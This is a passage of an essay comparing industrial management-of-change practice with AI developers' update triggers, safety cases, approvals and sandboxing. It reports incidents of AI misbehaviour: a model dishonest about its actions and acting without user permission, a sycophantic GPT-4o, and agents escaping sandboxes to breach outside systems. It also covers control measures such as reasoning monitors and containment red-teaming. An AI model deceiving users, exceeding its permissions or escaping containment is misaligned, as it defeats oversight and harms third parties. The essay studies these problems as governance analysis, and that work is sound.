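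OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a risk threshold not covered by existing safeguards. Its examples include every frontier model meant for external release, significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. The last example is hard to screen for, because someone has to test an update to find out whether its gains are unexpectedly large.

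Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI's safety framework was also being rewritten. Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to customers. These reviews are easy to apply because everyone can see when a model is about to reach new people. But a model that customers already have has passed both reviews, so updates to it need a separate rule.

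| Developer | First published trigger | Rule in 2026 | What staff compare the model with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | Risk report every three to six months; separate analysis of a "significantly more capable" model | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold rise, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Material gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | The last checkpoint that had a full assessment |
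| OpenAI | Twofold rise, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Deployment that could reach a threshold existing safeguards don't cover; review at each stage | Existing reports on capabilities and safeguards |

All three have replaced a crude number with judgement. There is a reasonable case for this, since a fourfold rise in effective compute may not make a model more dangerous, while a small amount of post-training may make it much more so. But judgement makes the decision harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and concluded that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. An auditor can recalculate a multiple, but if the trigger is "significantly more capable", the auditor can check that somebody made the judgement and recorded the reasons but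 has no fixed standard to hold it to. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that developers' own accounts of their revisions often omit material changes, so outsiders may not even know that a trigger has changed.

Stelling and colleagues also note that threats can change while a model stays the same, for example when attackers find a new technique. If only the developer's own changes trigger reviews, a change in threats won't prompt one, which is a good reason to keep scheduled reviews as well.

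### The legal triggers

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a model report, which explains why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code's safety and security chapter, they must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that justification. The Code's examples include:

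- a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through further post-training or access to new tools;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one;
- developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations.

If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that would trigger an update, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before putting the changed model on the market.

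Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are the tools, access and other circumstances that determine what it can do in practice. The Code includes both, so it covers more changes than a trigger based on capability alone would. The GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering could count as a change in propensities, though the developer would still have to decide whether the change was material to a systemic risk.

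The Code also requires developers to reassess their most capable models on the market at least every six months, a rule that METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns into sample company policy. A developer need not reassess a model if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. Companies that release a model every three to four weeks could often use the exception for an imminent release, although it won't always apply because many of those releases are smaller models.

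METR's draft adds lighter, possibly automated tests at more frequent points, including at each doubling of effective compute, at the end of each post-training phase, and before the developer gives the model new tools or gives new teams access to it. If a light test reveals a material change, a full assessment follows. This seems the most practical of the designs described here, because screeners get evidence about the model before they decide, and the tests are light enough to repeat every few weeks.

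OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company intends to meet the European and Californian rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and will revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase its risk.

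California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results in the report. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

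The Act does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The developer therefore sets its own criteria but then has to follow them. Stelling and colleagues note that the Act provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Developers have some reason to keep their definitions vague, because vague definitions are harder to enforce.

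The Californian trigger mainly governs disclosure. A developer can meet it by publishing on the day of deployment, whereas the EU Code requires the developer to finish assessing a deliberate, material change before the changed model goes on the market. Only the EU rule puts the review before the change takes effect, as a chemical engineer would expect.

### How small changes add up

Every trigger needs a baseline, an earlier version to compare the new one with. Suppose a developer's trigger is a fourfold increase in effective compute, and the developer makes four updates that each multiply effective compute by 1.5. If the baseline is the version that last had a full assessment, effective compute reaches 1.5 times the baseline after one update, 2.25 after two, 3.38 after three and 5.06 after four, so the fourth update sets off the trigger.

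If the developer instead compares each update with the one before, the ratio is always 1.5 and the trigger never fires. After ten updates the model would be nearly 58 times the last fully assessed version, even though every screening decision had followed the rule. In general, if the baseline is fixed and each update multiplies the total by *g*, a trigger set at a multiple *T* fires at the first update whose number is at least ln *T* / ln *g*. For example, if each update is 1.1 times the one before, a fourfold trigger fires at the fifteenth update. If the baseline resets at every update, the trigger never fires as long as *g* is below *T*.

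The effects of real updates add up. *Proportional oversight* compared models with their own initial releases and found that updates had raised accuracy by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning. Neither skill is dangerous, but a capability that matters for safety could grow in the same gradual way.

Only a full assessment should reset the baseline, so that small gains don't add up unnoticed. Google DeepMind's framework makes this explicit by having staff look for gains relative to the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment, its name for a full one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did the same. Anthropic's current wording is less clear, because the baseline includes any model whose relevant risks the company has analysed in public, and a system card, the document of test results that accompanies a new model, counts as such an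 analysis. This works if every system card contains a thorough assessment, but if some rest mainly on the claim that a model is only slightly better than the last one, small gains can still add up unnoticed. An auditor could check for this by tracing the argument in each system card back to the last assessment that didn't rely on comparison with an earlier model.

Changes of different kinds are harder to add together. A looser filter and a new browser tool, for example, have no common measure that could be totaled and compared with a threshold. A developer can still list everything that has changed since the last full assessment and have the screener read the whole list, not just the latest item. It can also require a full assessment after a set number of changes or months, whatever the screener has decided. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would catch combinations that no single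 screening decision would.

### When the model stays the same

Capability triggers also miss changes to serving software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. None involved a new version of the model.

One fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

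Another fault came from a configuration error on 25 August. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with probabilities. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The remaining fault is the most instructive for a screener. Engineers had earlier added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In late August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and after its removal Claude Haiku 3.5 began selecting tokens incorrectly. A screener could easily have mistaken the change for a repair with some tidying up. A chemical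 plant would review the removal of a temporary support, because people may have come to depend on it without knowing.

These faults made the models less useful but no more dangerous, so they are only indirect evidence about severe risks. But if serving faults can change which words a model outputs, a capability evaluation from July might no longer be accurate in September.

Staff would learn to evade a full risk assessment for every adjustment to server traffic. Limits on the output are more practical, such as an alarm if characters from the wrong alphabet appear or if the refusal rate on a fixed set of test questions leaves its normal range. Anthropic's own tests missed the problems that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Equilon's sensors were similarly limited, because they measured the wall of the drum and not the tar in the middle. Anthropic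 said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

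## Assessing, approving and closing out a change

Once a screener sends a change for full assessment, someone has to decide how thorough the assessment should be. It could take an hour with a checklist or several weeks of formal study, and a developer that releases a model every three to four weeks can't spend several weeks on every change.

### Choosing the depth of the study

The best-known formal method in the process industries is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team from several disciplines reviews a design one section at a time, using guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to imagine what could go wrong, for example no flow in a pipe or more pressure in a vessel. For each deviation, the team identifies its causes and consequences and recommends further action if the existing protection is inadequate.

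In HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures*, the British regulator advises companies to write down how they decide what level of HAZOP a modification needs, if any. The decision should take account of:

- the degree of hazard and the extent of the change;
- the worst accident likely to result from it;
- earlier HAZOPs of the item that is changing.

HSE wants a competent person other than the HAZOP chair to make this decision, presumably so that nobody decides how much scrutiny their own study should involve.

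The worst outcome of a small change can be severe, as with a few lines of code that let a coding assistant send email. HSE also warns that a change can affect distant parts of a plant, so the study has to consider the whole plant.

A HAZOP has up to six stages, and HSE considers them just as applicable to modifications as to new plants. The right-hand column below lists suggested equivalents for a new round of post-training. These are illustrations and don't come from any published standard.

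| Stage | In a plant | For a round of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify major hazards and check that key data are available | List the severe risks and the tests available for each |
| 2 | Coarse study of the flowsheet | Review the training plan before training starts |
| 3 | Full study of the frozen piping diagram | Test the finished weights with the filters and tools that customers will get |
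| 4 | Check that staff have carried out all the actions | Confirm that every promised safeguard is working |
| 5 | Pre-commissioning check | Confirm that the tested version is the one going out |
| 6 | Safety audit after a few months of operation | Review incidents after some weeks of use |

In the third stage, "frozen" means that nobody is still altering the design. If any of OpenAI's late changes to GPT-6.2 affected the weights or the safeguards, staff would have had to repeat the relevant tests to meet this condition.

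A HAZOP identifies hazards but doesn't estimate how likely they are. If a hazard remains after the team's actions, HSE recommends a further analysis to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Plant engineers can often use failure records for valves and pumps in that analysis, but an AI developer has little comparable history for a model that is a few weeks old.

### The assessment at CONDEA Vista

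In 1998, the night shift at CONDEA Vista's Baltimore plant injected steam without a specialist review. Operators had earlier added water, which did receive a specialist review that CSB describes in some detail.

The plant had recently switched its catalyst ingredient from aluminium chloride to powdered aluminium. The powder was denser, and operators had at first fed in too much of it. The agitator couldn't keep it moving, so it settled and blocked the outlet at the bottom of the reactor. Neither high-pressure nitrogen nor several hours of flushing with oil cleared the blockage.

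A plant chemist then tested a sample of the sludge. He had found that fresh aluminium powder didn't react with water, but the sludge did, giving off heat and a white gas, hydrochloric acid. After trying various water-based solutions, he still decided that water was a suitable solvent. An engineer estimated the volume of solids in the reactor, the energy the reaction could release and the heat water could absorb. Together they recommended an 8:1 ratio of water, added as fast as possible so that the surplus would limit the temperature rise.

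Operators added the water with the agitator running. The temperature shown in the control room rose by 5 to 10°C and levelled off, and the chemist and the engineer went home.

CSB found several weaknesses in this work. Gas could escape freely from the laboratory sample, but the reactor held far more reactive material and was much more enclosed, even with its vents and relief system. The plan also depended on precise execution, because adding the water slowly or with interruptions could release significant heat. The temperature sensor was in a stagnant pipe between the reactor and another vessel, so it didn't accurately show the process temperature.

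According to CSB, a hazard analysis "could have assisted" in finding such problems. CSB's caution is reasonable, because steam set off the explosion and nobody can be sure that a formal study of the water plan would have prevented it. But a HAZOP team considering "more temperature" would have had good reason to ask how operators would detect a rise, and that might have led them to the misplaced sensor. There was also time to ask, since CSB notes that the situation was not an emergency that required a rapid decision.

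An AI developer can make the same mistake by testing a model on short, isolated questions and then giving it long tasks with real tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. The trial was small enough to stop, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

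### The flattering GPT-4o

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, meaning one that flattered users and agreed with them excessively. The update finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

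Before launching the update, OpenAI staff ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, tests of general behaviour, and safety tests aimed mostly at serious misuse. They also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although the company's researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

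Expert testers also used the model by hand, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The user trial was weak evidence because staff had trained the model partly on users' approval and then treated users' approval as a sign that the training had gone well. A model that had learned to flatter would tend to do well in such a trial. The misplaced Baltimore sensor did not have this problem, because the sludge could not learn to influence its reading.

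OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to stop a launch, even without conclusive numbers. OpenAI also planned an optional trial phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle ones. The rule on stopping a launch is probably the most important of these changes, because testers had already noticed something was wrong and their concern had not been enough to delay the release.

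OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 but hoped to train the same base model further. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission.

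This is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI can refuse a change late in the process and at some commercial cost. It is weaker evidence that the company has fixed the problem it had with GPT-4o, because Jain could point to test results that had got worse, whereas in April 2025 the only warning was the testers' unease about a model with good results.

### Safety cases for training runs

Unlike a chemical plant, which usually becomes dangerous when it starts up, an AI model can cause harm while the developer is still training it, particularly if it can run code and reach a network. A review before release would come too late for those risks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development, and that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

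OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context is part of the argument, so a safety case for a model without internet access doesn't cover the same model with it.

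OpenAI's guidelines would have the case address three technical matters, the first of which is alignment training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, staff and AI agents would check the training data for flaws, and graders would penalise models that exploit the test environment for a higher score. Developers would also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which such awareness blocks progress. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to evade people who monitor that reasoning.

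The second matter is containment. Staff would repeatedly use partly trained versions of the model to attack its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs, and then close the gaps they found. They would store transcripts of the model's actions where nobody can later edit them. The third is live monitoring, with an alert to a person on call and an automatic pause if nobody responds in time.

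*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the financial journalist 卜, gives the fullest account of the approval process. When the case is complete, another member of the team writes a dissent report, setting out any flaws they find in the argument and a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the case. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate it, OpenAI would pause every affected run.

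The dissent report records an objection and requires someone to reply, so it would have suited the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off. An auditor can also compare the objections with the replies. However, whoever writes the report belongs to the same team and may be reluctant to delay colleagues' work.

Change procedures are hard to apply to reinforcement learning because the model changes throughout the run and no one can review each step. A workable safety case would have to set limits for the run, such as the tools the model may use, the networks it can reach and the capabilities the containment was designed to handle. Staff could train freely within these limits but would need a new review to exceed them.

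OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by staff or customers. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, along with the reviews between stages of deployment.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a related plan in which outside auditors would judge a safety case before a company deploys a model, and the company would have to halt development if they found the case unconvincing. He argues that blocking deployments may slow progress too late and does nothing about other dangers, such as the theft of research. More fundamentally, he argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case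 that a model capable of serious harm is safe. The auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements under commercial pressure, and companies would carry on with the auditors' approval.

OpenAI's version partly avoids the complaint about timing because it applies to training. The fundamental objection is harder to answer. A safety case can still be useful as a list of assumptions, which a reviewer can use to see which changes would invalidate it. But the list only helps reviewers see when a case has stopped being valid, and a well-organised document does not prove that the run is safe.

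In early December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open how to enforce this and what role governments might play. They favour basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without reaching the threshold at which its developer must show again that its safeguards are adequate.

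### Who may sign

HSE expects competent, senior people to formally authorise a plant modification after a technical investigation. Only authorised staff should amend operating procedures or issue temporary instructions. HSE considers it good practice for several departments to authorise the procedures, for example operations, technical, quality, and health, safety and environment.

CONDEA Vista had no such step for abnormal situations. The process supervisor who agreed to the steam had not been in the plant that day. The CSB thinks that under a proper authorisation procedure, a technical manager would have reviewed the plan and might have found its flaws.

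Approvers need competence as well as seniority. *Practical experience with Management of Change* (Laughland, 2018) summarises audits and reviews that the engineering consultancy ABB carried out at industrial sites. A British gas terminal needed a way to ensure that only trained and validated people could approve changes, and several other sites had not defined what competence people in the process needed. Staff often complained about the number of signatures. Laughland suggests that some companies had added signatories to make up for inexperienced reviewers, and recommends considering a short form for simple changes as well as a long one.

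Extra signatures help more when approvers review independently. Suppose that three people must all approve a change, and each has a 40% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they review independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If the second and third simply trust the first, the chance is still 40%. OpenAI's three kinds of veto-holder would presumably read the same safety case, so their chance of all missing the flaw would be somewhere in between. The dissent report might lower that chance by giving them a second view of the evidence.

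The approver should also be somebody with no personal stake in the change going ahead. A product manager with a launch date to meet is poorly placed to judge a safeguard that would delay it. OpenAI says that its decisions on whether the protections at each stage are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. An auditor would want to know which decisions went to those bodies and who chose them.

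### An edit to Grok that nobody approved

A company can have a sensible approval rule and still let people bypass it. At about 3.15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at the AI developer xAI edited, without approval, the system prompt for the version of its Grok model that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions.

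In a public statement that week, xAI called the edit an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, and the person had circumvented it. xAI didn't name the person or explain how they had done it. It announced that it would:

- publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could see and comment on every change;
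- add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review;
- set up a team to watch for bad answers at all hours.

The added checks deal most directly with what went wrong. If the live system accepts a new prompt only after a second person has approved it, an employee can't skip the review by ignoring a rule. Companies usually keep an emergency override, and they need to restrict and log its use, or employees can use it to avoid the review. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders spot odd instructions, but they can't easily confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. Round-the-clock monitoring can only shorten an incident that has already begun.

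Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI attributed them to an update elsewhere in the code, which had brought outdated instructions back into use for about 16 hours. Controls need to cover every route by which text reaches the model as an instruction, because a control that covers only the system prompt file would miss a change like that.

### Temporary and emergency changes

Laughland's findings suggest that companies often neglect the end dates of temporary changes. One refinery needed to set a time limit on temporary changes and make formal arrangements for emergency ones. A chemical plant in the Middle East needed to review its open change records regularly, to stop temporary changes from running past their end dates and unapproved changes from going into use.

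Software makes an end date easier to enforce, because an engineer can set a permission to expire automatically. When a temporary change reaches its end date, the system should default to its more restrictive state. If a team gives a model under test access to an outside website for two hours, the access should close automatically. If a team adds an extra filter after an attack, the filter should stay until somebody reviews it, because automatic expiry would remove protection while nobody was paying attention.

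OpenAI made an emergency change during the GPT-4o episode. Late on Sunday 27 April 2025, staff altered the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Altering the prompt first was a sensible way to limit harm quickly. But an instruction written to restrain a flattering model might make the less flattering previous version curt, so somebody has to check whether to keep the instruction once that version is back.

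An emergency route with a shortened review is easiest to justify for changes that restrict what a model can do, such as switching off a tool. Approvers should be much more reluctant to disable a filter that is slowing the service down, even if customers are complaining. Restrictions can also do harm, for example by cutting off a hospital that relies on the model, so they still need a fuller review soon afterwards.

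### The trailers at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City when they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency discharges, whose vent stack opened to the air. This formed a vapour cloud, which an idling vehicle probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the CSB, all 15 died in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the drum.

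Contractors were using the trailers as offices while they worked on a different unit. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) explains that BP had put the trailers there mainly for convenience. BP's policy required a change review for each trailer.

Staff began a review on 27 September 2004 for one double-wide trailer, which they intended to remove at the end of April 2005. The review team brainstormed possible problems, then filled in a checklist, correctly noting that the trailer would be within 350 feet (107 metres) of two process units. This required them to analyse the site using a company workbook, but nobody on the team had learned how to use it. Instead, they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior layout and measured the trailer's distance from a catalyst warehouse.

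BP's procedure also barred staff from starting a change until they had resolved every action from the hazard analysis, and the unit's superintendent had to authorise the change. Contractors moved into the trailer in November 2004. When the explosion happened about four months later, two actions were still open and the superintendent had never approved the change.

In January and February 2005, BP placed nine more trailers in the same area without a review. Under the workbook, a cluster of trailers counted as one building, so a proper review would have considered the people in all ten trailers. After the explosion, BP found that it had placed most of the refinery's mobile office trailers without a change review.

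These were clear breaches of BP's own procedure, but a trained team that followed every instruction might still have approved the site. The procedure required an analysis for trailers closer than 350 feet but did not forbid putting them there, and CSB found that the criteria in use underestimated how vulnerable people in trailers were to an explosion. The hazard analyses of the unit had also failed to identify that overfilling the tower could send liquid into the drum.

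The check before start-up was more likely than the earlier review to have saved the contractors. BP required managers to confirm before a restart that all non-essential people had left the unit and neighbouring units. Staff carried out none of the steps in that check. If they had, the trailers would probably have been empty, whatever the review had concluded.

A year earlier, in March 2004, BP's auditors had found that the refinery was still making changes before sign-off and before resolving the actions, and that 20% of open process safety actions were overdue. Unfinished actions were common elsewhere too. Laughland describes a programme of refinery inspections from 2007 to 2011 in which OSHA cited companies 52 times for failing to address hazard analysis findings, the third most frequent specific violation.

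Frequent releases make open actions harder for an AI developer to manage. If a reviewer approves a launch on condition that the team adds a new monitoring tool within 60 days, and a model is released every 22 days, two more models will come out before the deadline. The team may assess both as if the tool already existed. A change record should therefore distinguish actions that must be complete before launch from those that can wait, and the assessment of the next model should list any actions still open from the last one. Actions also need a new owner when people change jobs. Laughland mentions a chemical plant whose handovers needed to include open actions.

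### Starting again after a pause

OpenAI used something close to a pre-start-up check in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited and secure way to run code, and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. OpenAI said in August that many workloads for its Astra models would stay paused until staff had moved them to environments that met the new standard, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

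OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out smaller runs to observe the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. A chemical company might try a new process in a pilot plant for the same reason. Small trials are less conclusive for AI, because a larger run may produce abilities that the smaller ones did not.

Under the new monitoring, teams also had to pause an activity again if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm, according to Help Net Security. The September guidelines made the pause automatic if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. Automatic pauses are safer overnight, but frequent false alarms would give engineers a reason to raise the alert threshold, which is a change that needs review.

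Several incidents in 2026 involved models that reached outside systems from test or training environments. The published explanations mostly attribute these incidents to faults that were present from the start, not to a particular unreviewed change. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, which is a criticism of the original design. In September an OpenAI agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) describes misconfigured evaluations in cases going back to April. A misconfiguration can be an original error or the result of a later edit, so a change may or may not have caused those cases.

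The fault had been in the sandbox since staff built it, so a check before first use might have found it, but a review of later changes to the sandbox would not have. A rule that treats every new model as a change to the environments that have to contain it might also have led staff to find the fault, because they would have had to reassess the sandbox for each model. A sandbox that was adequate for one model can be inadequate for a stronger one, even if nobody has changed the sandbox. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape, which tests the containment against the current models.

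OpenAI has also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. BP made a similar decision after Texas City, when it drew exclusion zones around areas where explosions were possible and moved occupied trailers out of them. The CSB's 20th-anniversary digest on the disaster lists better trailer placement among the industry's improvements. With a fixed exclusion zone, a review team no longer needs to know how to use the workbook, but someone still has to make sure trailers aren't parked inside the zone.

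## Approving classes of change in advance

A safety case that sets limits for a training run and lets staff work freely within them is a form of advance approval. The same approach can cover other changes. A regulator or a company's board approves a specified range of changes and the tests each one must pass. Staff can then make any change within that range without asking again, as long as it passes its tests. A change that falls outside the range or fails a test needs new approval.

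Advance approval is for changes that bear on the risk assessment, and so don't pass screening, but are familiar enough to test in a standard way. Without it, a developer that retunes a safety filter twice a week has to carry out a full assessment each time or pretend the changes are trivial.

### Nuclear plants

An American nuclear plant operates on the basis of a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it has to withstand and the calculations that show it would withstand them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines the report before granting a licence. Afterwards, section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) determines which changes the operator can make without the NRC's prior approval.

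The government's online edition of the code has the current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. It covers changes to procedures and safety calculations as well as equipment, and any test that would take the plant outside what the report describes. The operator must obtain a licence amendment first if the change affects the technical specifications in the licence, or if it would:

1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
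2. make important equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the report;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
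7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of calculation that the report relies on.

An operator may therefore make a change that slightly increases a known risk, but needs permission for one that could cause a new kind of accident, however unlikely. The rule doesn't define "minimal" numerically. It also compares each change with the report as amended by earlier changes, so small increases can add up. The seventh criterion is stricter, because an operator can't change any of the limits it covers without permission.

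The eighth criterion would be useful at an AI developer. A company can make an unchanged model look safer by replacing a dangerous-capability test with an easier one, so a change of test should need approval too. A nuclear operator can change part of an approved method without seeking approval only if the results are essentially the same or more cautious.

Operators usually screen a change before they measure it against the eight criteria. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a guide for the agency's inspectors, explains that a change needs a full evaluation if it has any adverse effect on a function described in the safety report. The size of the effect doesn't matter at this stage, and a benefit elsewhere doesn't cancel it out. By the same logic, a filter update that blocked more requests about cyberattacks but fewer about toxins would need an evaluation, whatever the net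 effect. Operators also have to look for indirect effects. For example, a change to a pump's bearings needs an evaluation if it could impair the pump, even if the report never mentions the bearings. The guide warns inspectors that a word search of the report can miss these effects.

When the operator evaluates a change and makes it without an amendment, it must keep a written evaluation of why no amendment was needed. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of these changes and a summary of each evaluation. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. The two-year interval suits a power station, but an AI developer at its present pace would release roughly 30 models between reports.

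### How inspectors check the operator's decisions

The rule relies on the operator to judge its own changes honestly, so the NRC inspects a sample of those judgements. Inspectors read screenings that found no evaluation necessary as well as full evaluations, because the full evaluations cover only changes that the operator had already taken seriously. For a site with one reactor, NRC guidance (2006) set a minimum sample of five evaluations and ten decisions not to do a full evaluation, most of which were to be screenings.

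Later procedures dropped this fixed split. The NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) required inspectors to review at least seven evaluations or screenings per site every four years. They had to verify that the operator had screened each change correctly, was right to proceed without an amendment, and had updated the safety report. Before the visit, they were to look through a number of changes and pick complex ones, because a change's title in the operator's list may not show how much it involved.

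A smaller inspection replaced this one on 1 July 2026. Under the NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), two or three inspectors spend 175 to 210 hours on a site's engineering every three years, or 58 to 70 hours a year, compared with about 105 under the old inspection. The new procedure has no separate minimum for 50.59 decisions and allows about five hours for each one. Of its five sample inspection plans, three include only one such decision and two include none, although inspectors may also come across these decisions while reviewing larger modifications. Inspectors can still ask for a list of every screening and evaluation from the past four years, so the operator can't know which ones they will choose.

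The NRC also wants to let operators do more without its approval. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a rule proposed in July 2026 that would let operators use numerical risk estimates, such as the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase in risk is minimal. Operators could also adopt some new calculation methods without permission if the NRC had approved their programme for validating such methods. The agency would then review how an operator establishes that its models are credible, instead of reviewing each model. This would extend advance approval to methods of analysis, and AI developers that revise their evaluations every few months might want something similar.

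When the NRC published the proposal, its chairman hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes an NRC commissioner's warning in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people. There is a reasonable case for letting operators make more low-risk changes on their own authority. But the more they decide for themselves, the more the arrangement depends on inspection, and the NRC is also cutting its inspection hours.

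### Medical devices

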